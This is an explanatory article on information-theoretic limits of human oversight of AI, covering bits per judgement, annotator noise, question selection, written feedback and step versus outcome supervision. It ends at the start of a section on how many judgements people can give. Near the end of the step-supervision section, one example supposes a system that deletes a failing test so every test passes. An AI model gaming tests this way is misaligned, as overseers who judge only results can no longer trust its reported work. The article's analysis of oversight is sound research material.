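# Information-theoretic limits on human oversight of AI systems

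## Bits, channels and the two directions of oversight

Human oversight of an AI system means that people evaluate what the system does and use their evaluations to train it, correct it or decide whether to trust it. Most of these evaluations are short. A person picks the better of two answers, gives a rating out of five, or approves an action the system has proposed. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much information such a message can convey. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, however much thought went into it. One argument in AI safety is that if judgements convey so little, and if human values (or the dispositions of a large model) are as complicated as they seem, then people may be unable to steer or check AI systems through judgements alone.

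Whether the argument works depends on how much a judgement conveys, about what, and to whom. The overseer, or supervisor, is the person or group who judges the system. A judgement is one act of evaluation, such as a comparison, rating, approval or written comment. A model's "values" are whatever consistently determines which outcomes or actions it favours, including in situations that nobody has observed yet, whether or not it has an inner life.

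### From judgements to a trained model

The best-known way of training on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between the model's answers and train a separate "reward model" to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

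The middle step usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the notation of *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), with $y_w$ for the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other, it minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all prompts $x$ in the data. The language model then learns to maximise

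$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from where they began, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

No person takes part in that last step. The language model trains against the reward model, which is a proxy reward, meaning that it only approximates what the designers want. Lambert calls the signal "at best a proxy objective" and gives this as the reason for penalising drift. The scores are also relative. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. This is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. RLHF is now one part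 of a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. AI systems can also supply the comparisons in place of people. The information-theoretic argument depends mainly on the sequence in which a person's values influence some judgements, the judgements determine a reward model, and the reward model shapes the system.

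### Measuring what a judgement conveys

Suppose a system's designers have narrowed down what a person values to 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a list of the person's answers to ten trade-offs on which people differ, such as honesty against tact or privacy against convenience. Each trade-off has two possible answers, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. Shannon (1948) credits the word to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If the person answers truthfully on honesty against tact, the 1,024 hypotheses fall to 512. A second answer, on another trade-off, leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Identifying the true hypothesis therefore takes 10 bits, which ten perfect, well-chosen yes/no answers can provide.

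The choice of question matters a good deal. "Is it hypothesis number 417?" also has a yes/no answer, but the answer will almost certainly be no, so the question yields only about 0.011 bits on average. Asking about honesty versus tact ten times yields one bit in total.

Entropy generalises the count to cases where the possibilities are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to remove one's uncertainty about something:

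$$H(V) = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

For 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, this gives 10 bits. If the designers already had good reason to put half of their probability on one hypothesis, and spread the rest evenly over the other 1,023, the entropy would be about 6 bits. The prior, which is the set of probabilities a learner gives to the hypotheses before seeing any judgement, has changed, although the number of hypotheses has not.

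Mutual information is how many bits, on average, observing one thing tells you about another. Write $V$ for the person's values and $Y$ for a judgement. Then

$$I(V;Y) = H(V) - H(V \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid V)$$

where $H(V \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the values that remains, on average, once the judgement is in. A perfect answer on a fresh trade-off takes the uncertainty from 10 bits to 9, so the mutual information is one bit. The second form of the equation shows that a judgement can never convey more than its own entropy $H(Y)$. For a judgement with two possible outcomes that is at most one bit, and for a rating out of five it is at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$.

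Errors reduce the information a channel carries by more than their frequency suggests. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. It transmits 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per symbol. A line that garbles half of its symbols still delivers 500 correct ones a second but transmits no information, since the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin. Human judgements are noisy too, so real comparisons convey less than one bit each.

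A channel is anything that takes an input and gives an output depending on it, perhaps with noise. Its capacity is the most mutual information that one use of it can deliver:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Capacity is a maximum over all ways of choosing the inputs, so it describes the most a channel can carry. Shannon's example was a teletype with 32 symbols, which can carry five bits per symbol but may carry less, depending on what people send.

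### Processing, guessing and approximating

Three theorems connect these quantities to what a learner can achieve. The data processing inequality covers the pipeline from values to judgements to a trained system. Let $\hat V$ be the learner's estimate of the values $V$. If the learner's only access to $V$ runs through the judgements $Y$, then

$$I(V;\hat V) \le I(V;Y)$$

No processing of the judgements can add information about the values behind them. If a person has answered on five of ten independent trade-offs, no computation on those five answers will produce the sixth. This bound on the judgements alone applies only when the learner has no other source of information about $V$. If the learner has also read the person's letters, the inequality limits only what the judgements and letters together provide.

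The same reasoning applies to how an overseer forms and expresses a judgement. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as two stages, in which a person's values first shape an inner judgement and the person then expresses it. The feedback can carry no more information than the lower-capacity stage allows. A reviewer who distinguishes eight grades of quality but has only two buttons conveys at most one bit with each press. If the reviewer has only a vague sense that one answer is better, a free text box would not help them convey more.

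Fano's inequality turns a shortage of bits into a probability of error. For $M$ equally likely hypotheses,

$$P(\hat V \neq V) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(V;\hat V) + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

with information in bits. A learner whose information falls well short of $\log_2 M$ must therefore pick the wrong hypothesis with at least the stated probability. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, read it as a comparison between the uncertainty at the start, $\log_2 M$, and the information revealed. With 1,024 hypotheses and 5 bits, the error probability is at least $1 - 6/10$, or 40 per cent.

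That figure is lower than the error rate in the running example, where 32 hypotheses remain after five perfect answers and a guess among them is wrong 97 per cent of the time. The bound is lower because it has to hold for every way of delivering an average of five bits. An informant who reveals all ten answers half the time, and otherwise stays silent, also delivers five bits on average, and a learner with that informant errs only about half the time. Fano's inequality is a valid lower bound but often a loose one. Direct counting works better in small examples, and the inequality is more useful in large ones. Scarlett and Cevher show that $n$ yes/no observations can bring the error probability down to $\delta$ only if $n \ge (1-\delta)\log_2 M - 1$. With 1,000 independent trade-offs in place of ten, an error rate of 10 per cent would take at least 899 answers. Choosing each question in the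 light of earlier answers can bring each answer closer to a full bit, but it does not remove this limit, because each answer conveys at most one bit and the total information is at most the sum of what the single answers convey.

All of this demands the exact hypothesis, which is a harsh standard. A system that gets nine trade-offs right and one wrong has failed by Fano's measure as badly as one that gets all ten wrong. The rate-distortion function relaxes the demand. Choose a measure $d$ of how bad it is to act on $\hat V$ when the truth is $V$, and a tolerable average error $D$. Then

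$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat v \mid v)\,:\;\mathbb{E}\, d(V,\hat V) \,\le\, D} I(V;\hat V)$$

is the fewest bits needed to describe $V$ to within that average error. If the error is the share of trade-offs that the system gets wrong, the running example gives $R(D) = 10\,(1 - H_2(D))$ for $D$ up to one half, where $H_2(D)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $D$:

| Tolerated share of trade-offs wrong | Bits needed |
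|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0 |

Tolerating one mistake in ten nearly halves the requirement. The last row shows that no information is needed once the tolerated error is large enough, since a system that ignored the person and guessed would get half of the trade-offs right. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026), which translates rate-distortion theory into machine-checkable proofs, sets out the general result. The table's figures are theoretical limits. Collecting five answers one at a time leaves the other five trade-offs to guesswork, so a quarter of the list is wrong on average. The theoretical minimum for five bits is 11 per cent, but in general only an elaborate joint encoding of many such lists could approach it.

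*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) applies the rate-distortion function to agents that learn by trial and error, and shows that an agent needs no more information to find a good-enough action than to find the best one, and usually less. The paper also contrasts the function with capacity. Capacity is the most information a given channel can carry with the best choice of source. The rate-distortion function is the least information a channel must carry about a given source, in this case someone's values, to keep the error tolerable. An argument about the limits of oversight needs capacity to measure how much information judgements can supply, and the rate-distortion function to measure how much the task requires.

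### Bits that are not about values

Capacity is an upper limit on how much information a channel can carry, but the bits it carries may be irrelevant to what the overseer wants to know. Suppose a person always prefers the longer of two answers. If the longer one is equally often on the left and on the right, the recorded choices look like fair coin flips and carry a full bit each, but that bit only indicates which answer is longer. The mutual information with the person's ten trade-offs is zero, so a million such comparisons would not rule out any of the 1,024 hypotheses. Most of the problem in oversight concerns the meaning of messages, which Shannon deliberately set aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

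*NL-PAC* (2026) analyses a simple case of this failure, in which supervision runs through a written description. The labels depend only on the description and the case at hand, so they are the same whichever of several targets the writer had in mind. Suppose that two targets fit the description but disagree on 20 per cent of cases. Then, for at least one of them, any learner has an expected error rate of at least 10 per cent, however large the dataset. No learner can guarantee a lower error rate than one that ignores the labels and picks between the two targets by coin toss. The problem is not a shortage of bits but a lack of identifiability, the property that unlimited judgements of a given kind would settle which hypothesis is true.

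Having enough information about someone's values is necessary for getting them right, but far from sufficient. A learner may end up with all ten bits about those values, and its designers may still not know how to build a system that acts on them.

### Specification and audit

The discussion so far has concerned the specification direction, in which information about what people value flows from the overseer to the system. In the audit direction, information about what the system values flows from the system to the overseer. A single comparison involves both directions. The person reads two answers, perhaps a thousand words in total, which may reveal a good deal about the model that wrote them. The person then returns a verdict, which gives the system at most one bit.

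A limit on specification does not imply a limit on audit, or vice versa, because the two involve different unknowns, signals and receivers. Specification depends on $I(V;Y)$ and audit on $I(W;Z)$, where $W$ is the model's values and $Z$ is everything the overseer sees of its behaviour. No theorem bounds either quantity by the other. If a person hands a system a written list of the ten answers, all 10 bits have arrived. But if the overseer then watches the system only on tasks where all 1,024 hypotheses recommend the same action, its behaviour gives no evidence of whether it acts on the list. Conversely, if a small program's objective is legible in its source code, an overseer can read off the whole objective without having told the program anything about what people want.

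The two directions therefore need different remedies. Written instructions widen the specification channel but do little for an auditor, while tools for examining a model's internals help the auditor but do little for specification. In practice the directions affect each other, because an overseer who finds out what a model has misunderstood can choose the next judgement better. Much also depends on what an organisation records. If a reviewer studies a system for a week and files only "approved" or "rejected", colleagues who see only the file get at most one bit about the system, however much the reviewer learned.

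### The general argument

In the specification direction, the argument that information theory limits oversight has four premises:

1. A judgement carries few bits about what people value.
2. Overseers can give only so many judgements.
3. The target, a good enough description of what people value, needs many bits.
4. No other source supplies the missing bits.

It follows that oversight must leave errors. The quantities above make the step exact. If overseers give $n$ judgements of at most $C$ bits each, and all other sources together supply at most $K$ bits, then whenever

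$$nC + K < R(D)$$

the average error is greater than $D$. In the running example, five yes/no answers and no other source mean that at least 11 per cent of the trade-offs will come out wrong on average. The audit version has the same form. It replaces people's values with the model's, and judgements with whatever observations the overseer can make, and the other sources might include knowledge of how developers trained the model.

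Versions of the argument, or of its parts, appear across recent work. *STRIDE* (2026), on training models to reason, uses the first premise. A reward of 0 or 1 for a whole chain of reasoning carries at most one bit about the guidance the model needs, so two solutions with quite different logical mistakes can receive the same 0. For the third premise, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the claim that human preferences are "too complex to codify". This claim is suggestive, but it does not establish how many bits are involved. People cannot codify how they recognise a friend's voice either, yet picking out one friend among a thousand takes only about 10 bits.

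*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) models the human and the AI as agents of limited capacity. It derives that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the gap between them, but only logarithmically with the accuracy wanted, assuming that the gap carries over to the categories each agent can distinguish. On this view, a more capable system needs more feedback from the same people. The estimate assumes that each comparison provides one to two bits, but a choice between two answers provides at most one, so the upper figure would require a richer form of answer. Cao goes further than the four premises allow and concludes that, if the capacity of the feedback channel is fixed, extra labels alone cannot push the error below a certain level. In the four-premise argument, extra labels do help, and errors remain because people run out of time to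 supply them.

A critic can deny any of the premises. Against the first, a critic can argue that a written comment can carry far more information than a comparison. The second is a claim about time and money, and both can change. The third is open to challenge because, under the rate-distortion function, the requirement falls quickly once some error is acceptable. Many critics reject the fourth because a model trained on a large body of human writing may contain a lot of information about human values before anyone judges its answers, which makes $K$ large. The inference is valid, so a critic must either reject at least one premise or accept the errors and dispute how much they matter. The last option is serious because $D$ is an average under a chosen measure of error, and a system that is wrong on 11 per cent of trade-offs might be wrong only on unimportant ones or might be wrong on the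 most important one.

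## How much one human judgement conveys

The general argument assumes that a judgement carries few bits about what people value. The number of bits depends partly on the judgement's format. A judgement can carry at most the logarithm of the number of different messages its format allows, and it carries that much only if every message is equally likely and none is a mistake.

| Format | Possible messages | Ceiling in bits |
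|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 2 | 1 |
| Five-point comparison, from "A much better" to "B much better" | 5 | 2.3 |
| Rating out of ten | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 |
| Comment of 1,024 tokens | about $10^{5300}$ | 17,600 |

A ranking of $K$ answers is one of $K!$ possible orders, so it conveys at most $\log_2 K!$ bits. Ranking four answers settles six pairwise comparisons but conveys at most 4.6 bits, because some comparisons follow from others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C.

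Developers often discard part of the information in a human judgement. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes interfaces ranging from a thumbs-up button to an eight-point comparison that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. An eight-point answer can convey up to three bits. But Lambert says almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to a winner and a loser before training, which leaves at most one bit.

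Ratings also lose information because annotators use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, collected both ratings and comparisons from annotators. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10 to 81 per cent. Someone who gives a 1 or a 5 in 81 per cent of cases can convey at most 1.8 bits per rating, against a ceiling of 2.3. Pooling everyone's scores will also make some differences between annotators look like differences between the things they rated. The annotators' rankings matched the group's consensus somewhat better when they made comparisons (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87), so a format with a higher ceiling does not necessarily deliver more usable information.

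### The cost of noise

Suppose that two annotators compare the same pairs of answers and agree 73 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each pair has a better answer, that each annotator picks it with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.73)-1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

If either answer was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a comparison conveys $1 - H_2(0.84) \approx 0.36$ bits about which it is. The 73 per cent agreement rate is lower than the annotators' accuracy, because only one of two people has to be wrong for them to disagree. Using 73 per cent as the accuracy would give only 0.16 bits.

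| Agreement between two annotators | Implied accuracy of each | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| 68% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |

The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Shared errors, such as a common habit of picking the longer answer, raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

The calculation also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. If instead 46 per cent of comparisons are so clear that everyone gets them right, and annotators can only guess on the rest, they still agree 73 per cent of the time. A learner that can tell the clear cases from the guesses gets a full bit from each clear case, or 0.46 bits per comparison on average. Otherwise, each label is just one that is right 73 per cent of the time, and is still worth 0.16 bits. This is an argument for keeping the graded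 answers that developers usually discard, because "much better" helps identify the clear cases.

Agreement rates in recent datasets fall in the middle of the table, though few convert directly into bits. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among human annotators approached 80 per cent on 300 samples, which the paper compares with a range of 60 to 75 per cent. Under the assumptions above, 80 per cent agreement implies about half a bit per label. The same paper found that language models used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. That would imply at least 0.70 bits per label if their errors were independent, which is doubtful for models with similar training.

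Other figures are harder to interpret. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per example, and found that annotators preferred different answers in 24 per cent of examples, leaving aside those where everyone was nearly indifferent. The agreement rate between pairs of annotators can be higher than 76 per cent, because a single dissenter is enough for an example to count as a disagreement. With three annotators, a pairwise agreement rate of 84 per cent already produces a dissenter in 24 per cent of examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for the successor dataset, which has 40,476 samples. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and this version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so two people who differ slightly count as almost agreeing even if they prefer different answers. A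 kappa of 0.890 is high, but it cannot be converted into bits per comparison without the underlying answers.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer as before in 68.0 per cent of cases. Where the original preference was slight, the figure was 58.6 per cent (17 of 29). With so small a sample, the true overall rate could be ten points higher or lower. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes were probably to a tie rather than to the other answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar inconsistency with more data. In PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had scored. In a second dataset, PluriHarms,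 the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may have had good reasons, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

### Disagreement about values

So far a disagreement has meant that somebody made a mistake. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, and 84 per cent of people prefer one kind of answer while 16 per cent prefer the other. Two people drawn at random still agree 73 per cent of the time, and the data from one label per person look exactly the same as if the disagreements were mistakes.

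If the learner does not know in advance which side has the majority, a label still conveys 0.36 bits about that. The other 0.64 bits, which were useless under the first interpretation, now describe the person who answered, because they indicate whether that person belongs to the majority. A judgement can therefore convey a full bit about the person who made it but only 0.36 bits about the population.

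If annotators disagree because of noise, developers should take a vote. Three annotators who are each right 84 per cent of the time produce a majority that is right 93 per cent of the time. If annotators disagree because they want different things, a vote discards the smaller group's preference, and collecting more labels only makes this more certain. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids this by training on the fraction of annotators who prefer each answer. That requires several labels per comparison, so the paper had to leave out most of a well-known set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which had only one label each.

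Collecting labels from several people does not separate noise from differing values. Asking the same person twice roughly does, since people who disagree only because of their values should repeat their own answers. The 68 per cent repetition rate suggests that much of the disagreement in preference data comes from instability in each person's answers, although actual preferences can also change in three days. In practice, disagreement surely reflects both noise and values, and the right number of bits depends on whether the designers want to know about one user, a majority or the whole spread of opinion. The spread takes more bits to describe, so if disagreement is treated as information, each judgement conveys more but the designers also need more information in total.

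### Choosing what to ask

A comparison also conveys little when the learner can predict the verdict. If the learner is already 95 per cent sure which answer is better, a verdict from the annotator who is right 84 per cent of the time conveys about 0.07 bits, a fifth of what it would convey if the learner had no idea. Collecting comparisons at random therefore becomes less efficient as training goes on, because the learner can predict more of the verdicts.

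The obvious remedy is to ask about whatever the learner finds hardest to predict, but that is not quite right. If two answers are equally good, the choice between them is a coin flip, and watching a coin flip teaches nothing about values. The better rule is to pick the question $Q$ whose answer $y$ has the most mutual information with the unknown parameters $\theta$ of the reward model:

$$I(\theta; y \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid Q, \theta)\big]$$

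The first term is large when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew the person's values. The Bradley–Terry model makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose that the learner has two equally likely hypotheses about how far A's score is ahead of B's:

| Hypotheses about A's lead | Predicted chance of choosing A | Expected bits |
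|---|---|---|
| +3 or −3 | 50% | 0.72 |
| +1 or −1 | 50% | 0.16 |
| +3 or +1 | 84% | 0.07 |
| 0 under both | 50% | 0 |

The answers to three of these questions are equally unpredictable, but the information they convey ranges from none to nearly three quarters of a bit. The best questions are those on which the person will have a clear opinion and the learner's hypotheses make different predictions about what it is.

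Following the rule exactly requires the learner to keep a set of plausible reward models and compare their predictions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier work used only small models, such as linear ones, because drawing plausible samples from a large model was too hard. The rule also depends on an accurate model of how people answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds a model of attention for robots that learn from comparisons of their movements. If two routes differ in speed and in their distance from a vase, and the person watches only the speed, the answer gives no information about the vase. A learner that ignores this will wrongly conclude that the person does not care about the vase. The paper's method chooses pairs that direct attention to the feature in doubt.

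Asking better questions may reduce the number of human labels needed to train a model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a method, tested on Google's Gemma language models, that matched conventional RLHF on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. If the labels were binary choices, each carried at most one bit, so the conventional method was getting the equivalent of no more than a tenth of a bit from each label. However, the result does not show how much of the reduction came from better questions, because the new method also updated the models continually as choices came in and added a small positive nudge to each training signal, besides tracking the reward model's uncertainty and using it to guide exploration. The paper also claims a thousandfold gain at one million labels, but that figure is an extrapolation.

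Choosing questions can also backfire when the judge is biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's errors may roughly cancel over an ordinary sample of comparisons. A selected sample has a different mix of comparisons, so the errors may all push the reward model in one direction.

### Written comments

A written comment can convey far more information than a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the capacity of a 1,024-token comment at about 17,600 bits, against 3.3 bits for a score out of ten. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can hold at most $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2$ bits.

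This figure counts every possible sequence of 1,024 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. People write grammatical sentences, in which each word is partly predictable from the words before it. The same point can also be worded in many ways, and the choice of wording uses bits without telling the learner anything about quality. The learner will already know some of the points. In the running example, a person who writes out their position on all ten trade-offs conveys 10 bits about them, whether the explanation takes forty tokens or 1,024. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues call the 17,600 bits an encoding capacity and say that the usable information may be much smaller.

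Even if a large discount leaves only ten bits per comment, that is ten times the most a comparison can convey, so comments might be much better. Ye and colleagues tested this idea with models as overseers. In the baseline, one model scored another's answers from 1 to 10 against a list of written criteria, and reinforcement learning used only the score. In the alternative, the same evaluator used its assessment to write general advice. A copy of the model being trained received this advice in its input, and training moved the original model's word-by-word probabilities towards the copy's.

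Training on advice did better than training on scores in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two trained models, two sources of feedback and five tests. It tied in one comparison and did worse in the other, on the AlpacaEval test with feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4o (37.4 per cent against 38.2). Most of the gains were modest. On held-out prompts of the kind used in training, Qwen3-8B went from 78.1 to 79.2 with scores and to 80.0 with advice from the same evaluator. The largest gains came on prompts from other sources, such as AlpacaEval, where OLMo-3-7B reached 50.8 per cent with advice and 45.9 with scores.

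A smaller experiment used the same pair of models throughout and varied the feedback. The last column gives the most information one judgement can convey, where the feedback format sets a limit.

| Feedback | Result on held-out prompts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.8 | – |
| One of ten stock suggestions | 66.3 | 3.3 bits |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 3.3 bits |
| Evaluator's full critique | 67.9 | – |
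| Written criteria only | 68.1 | – |
| General advice | 68.6 | up to 17,600 bits |

Advice improved the starting model by 3.8 points and scores improved it by 2.9, although advice had thousands of times the capacity. The stock suggestions (such as "Improve factual accuracy") had the same capacity limit as the scores and gave about half the benefit. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result for stock suggestions to low bandwidth, but scores with the same bandwidth did better. This comparison is confounded because scores and suggestions fed into different training algorithms. Still, the full critique contained the evaluator's whole assessment and did slightly worse than the advice distilled from it, so the content of the text seems to have mattered more than its capacity.

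There are other reasons for caution in applying these results to human oversight. GPT-4o both wrote the criteria and judged the results, though a check with a stronger evaluator showed the same trends. No person wrote any of the feedback. People take longer to write a comment than to click, so the relevant comparison for an overseer is bits per hour.

The score's ceiling becomes a serious restriction as a model improves and more of its answers earn top marks. If 90 per cent of answers score 10 and the rest are spread evenly over the other marks, a score carries at most 0.79 bits and does not show which of the top answers is best. A person who can tell those answers apart can still explain the difference in a comment.

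### Written principles

Overseers can also write down what they want before the model has produced anything. One sentence, such as "be honest even when tact would be more comfortable", settles a trade-off for every future case it applies to. With comparisons, which settle one case each, the learner has to infer the principle behind them, perhaps from hundreds of noisy examples.

Developers already write such principles. Lambert gives two examples from OpenAI: the instructions it gave annotators for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and the Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave. If developers give a page of instructions directly to the model, it receives the whole page at once. If they give the page only to annotators, who then return binary choices, the model receives at most one bit of information about the page per choice.

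The "written criteria only" condition in the experiment by Ye and colleagues is a small test of the direct route. The advised copy saw criteria for each prompt but no judgement of any answer, and training on it still recovered 3.3 of the 3.8 points that advice gained. However, accuracy on a separate instruction-following test fell from 68.0 to 65.6 per cent, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the criteria leading the copy to critique instead of doing the task. The criteria were also specific to each prompt, and a general document covering all of a model's behaviour would have to leave far more to interpretation.

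The weak point of this channel is interpretation. A sentence conveys a principle only to a reader who already understands its terms, so the channel's usefulness depends on what the model learned earlier. A description can also fit several intentions at once, as in the case from *NL-PAC*. The overseer knows which one was meant, so their judgements of particular cases can settle it. Principles and judgements therefore work well together, with the principles conveying most of the bits and the judgements used for cases where two readings would give different answers. The trained model may still not follow the principles, and Lambert notes that outsiders mostly cannot check whether it does, because companies do not publish the data that link the document to the behaviour.

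### Judging each step or only the result

An overseer can also convey more by judging smaller pieces of work. The overseer judges only the final result under outcome supervision, but every step under process supervision. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and one wrong step spoils the result. A verdict on the result then carries 0.94 bits, while verdicts on all the steps together carry 5.7 bits. But a learner with many outcomes to compare may be able to work out for itself which steps were bad.

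Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it often can. They assume that a solution's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and that the learner sees the steps but only the total reward. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the totals. If solutions that contain a certain step score higher than similar solutions without it, the step gets the credit. With $N$ solutions of $H$ steps each, the error in predicting how well a new strategy would do is at most of the order of

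$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $C$ measures coverage. Coverage is the largest ratio between how often the new strategy takes a step in a given situation and how often the data contain it. As long as $C$ stays moderate, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", the horizon being the number of steps. The phrase leaves room for large differences in practice. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps means that the same guarantee needs eight times as many solutions.

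*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), claims that labelling each step of a chain of reasoning has a large advantage over labelling only the outcome. The learner must produce a verifier, which decides whether a chain reaches the right answer. Under Guo's theorem, outcome labels require more examples than step labels by a factor proportional to $n/\ln n$ for chains of $n$ steps, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The theorem assumes that different models can produce the same final answers through different intermediate steps. In an experiment on mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, the measured factor was 4.8, against a prediction of 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the labels.

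The measurement is more persuasive than the theorem. As printed, the theorem's two error bounds both shrink in proportion to $n \log T / T$ for $T$ examples, so their ratio is not the claimed factor of $n/\ln n$. That factor has to come from a separate argument about locating one faulty step among $n$.

Even if Guo's theorem holds, it does not contradict the result of Jia and colleagues, as the thesis points out. A factor of $n/\ln n$ is smaller than $n$, so it fits within "polynomial factors". The two results differ partly in the task they address (choosing a strategy and training a verifier) and partly in what they count as a large gap. A factor of seven may be negligible to a theorist comparing it with an exponential one, but it could decide whether an organisation that pays experts for labels can afford a project.

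A real conflict would need an exponential gap, which *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives under different assumptions. Success requires every step to be valid, so the outcome is a product of step verdicts, not a sum. Each later step also blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. Emadi uses a stronger version of the data processing inequality, in which every step destroys at least a fixed share of the remaining information. In one example, where at most 0.85 of the information survives each step, 10,000 outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 47 places from the end. Ten times as many outcomes would add only about 14 steps. If the fraction is 0.90, 10,000 outcomes are enough to judge steps up to 72 places from the end. Judging intermediate checkpoints restores the signal, but for long processes the number of checkpoints needed grows almost in proportion to length.

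Emadi explains that this setting falls outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps. So coverage is the main assumption that separates "little advantage" from "overwhelming advantage". Outcomes can provide most of the information needed if the data contain plenty of examples of each step that a good strategy would take, but not in long tasks where good strategies depend on situations that the data rarely contain. Which case applies to a given language model is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a ten-line proof and a month of software development.

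Information about individual steps can help a learner even more when it includes the correct steps themselves. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when a learner sees complete chains of reasoning, the number of examples it needs does not grow with the length of the chains, provided that the rule generating each step comes from a class with finite VC dimension (a measure of flexibility). But an overseer who only marks steps as right or wrong supplies much less information than these demonstrations do.

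How much a judgement conveys also depends on how closely the steps and the result are linked. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies judges that write out their reasoning and are trained only on whether they predict the outcome correctly. It proves a lower bound on how much that reasoning must reveal about the individual steps. The bound weakens if the judge can predict outcomes by a shortcut, if it predicts them badly, or if good steps and good outcomes are only loosely connected.

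Jia and colleagues measure success by total reward, so they don't need to know which of two accounts of the steps is true if both give the same totals everywhere. The difference may matter a great deal to an overseer. For example, a system that deletes a failing test and one that repairs the code can both end with every test passing. An overseer who judges only the test results will have no reason to favour the repair, however many judgements they make.

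## How many judgements people can give

The second premise of the general argument is that overseers can give only a limited number of judgements. One limit is how fast people can produce information of any kind. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people produce about 10 bits a second, across tasks as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube.

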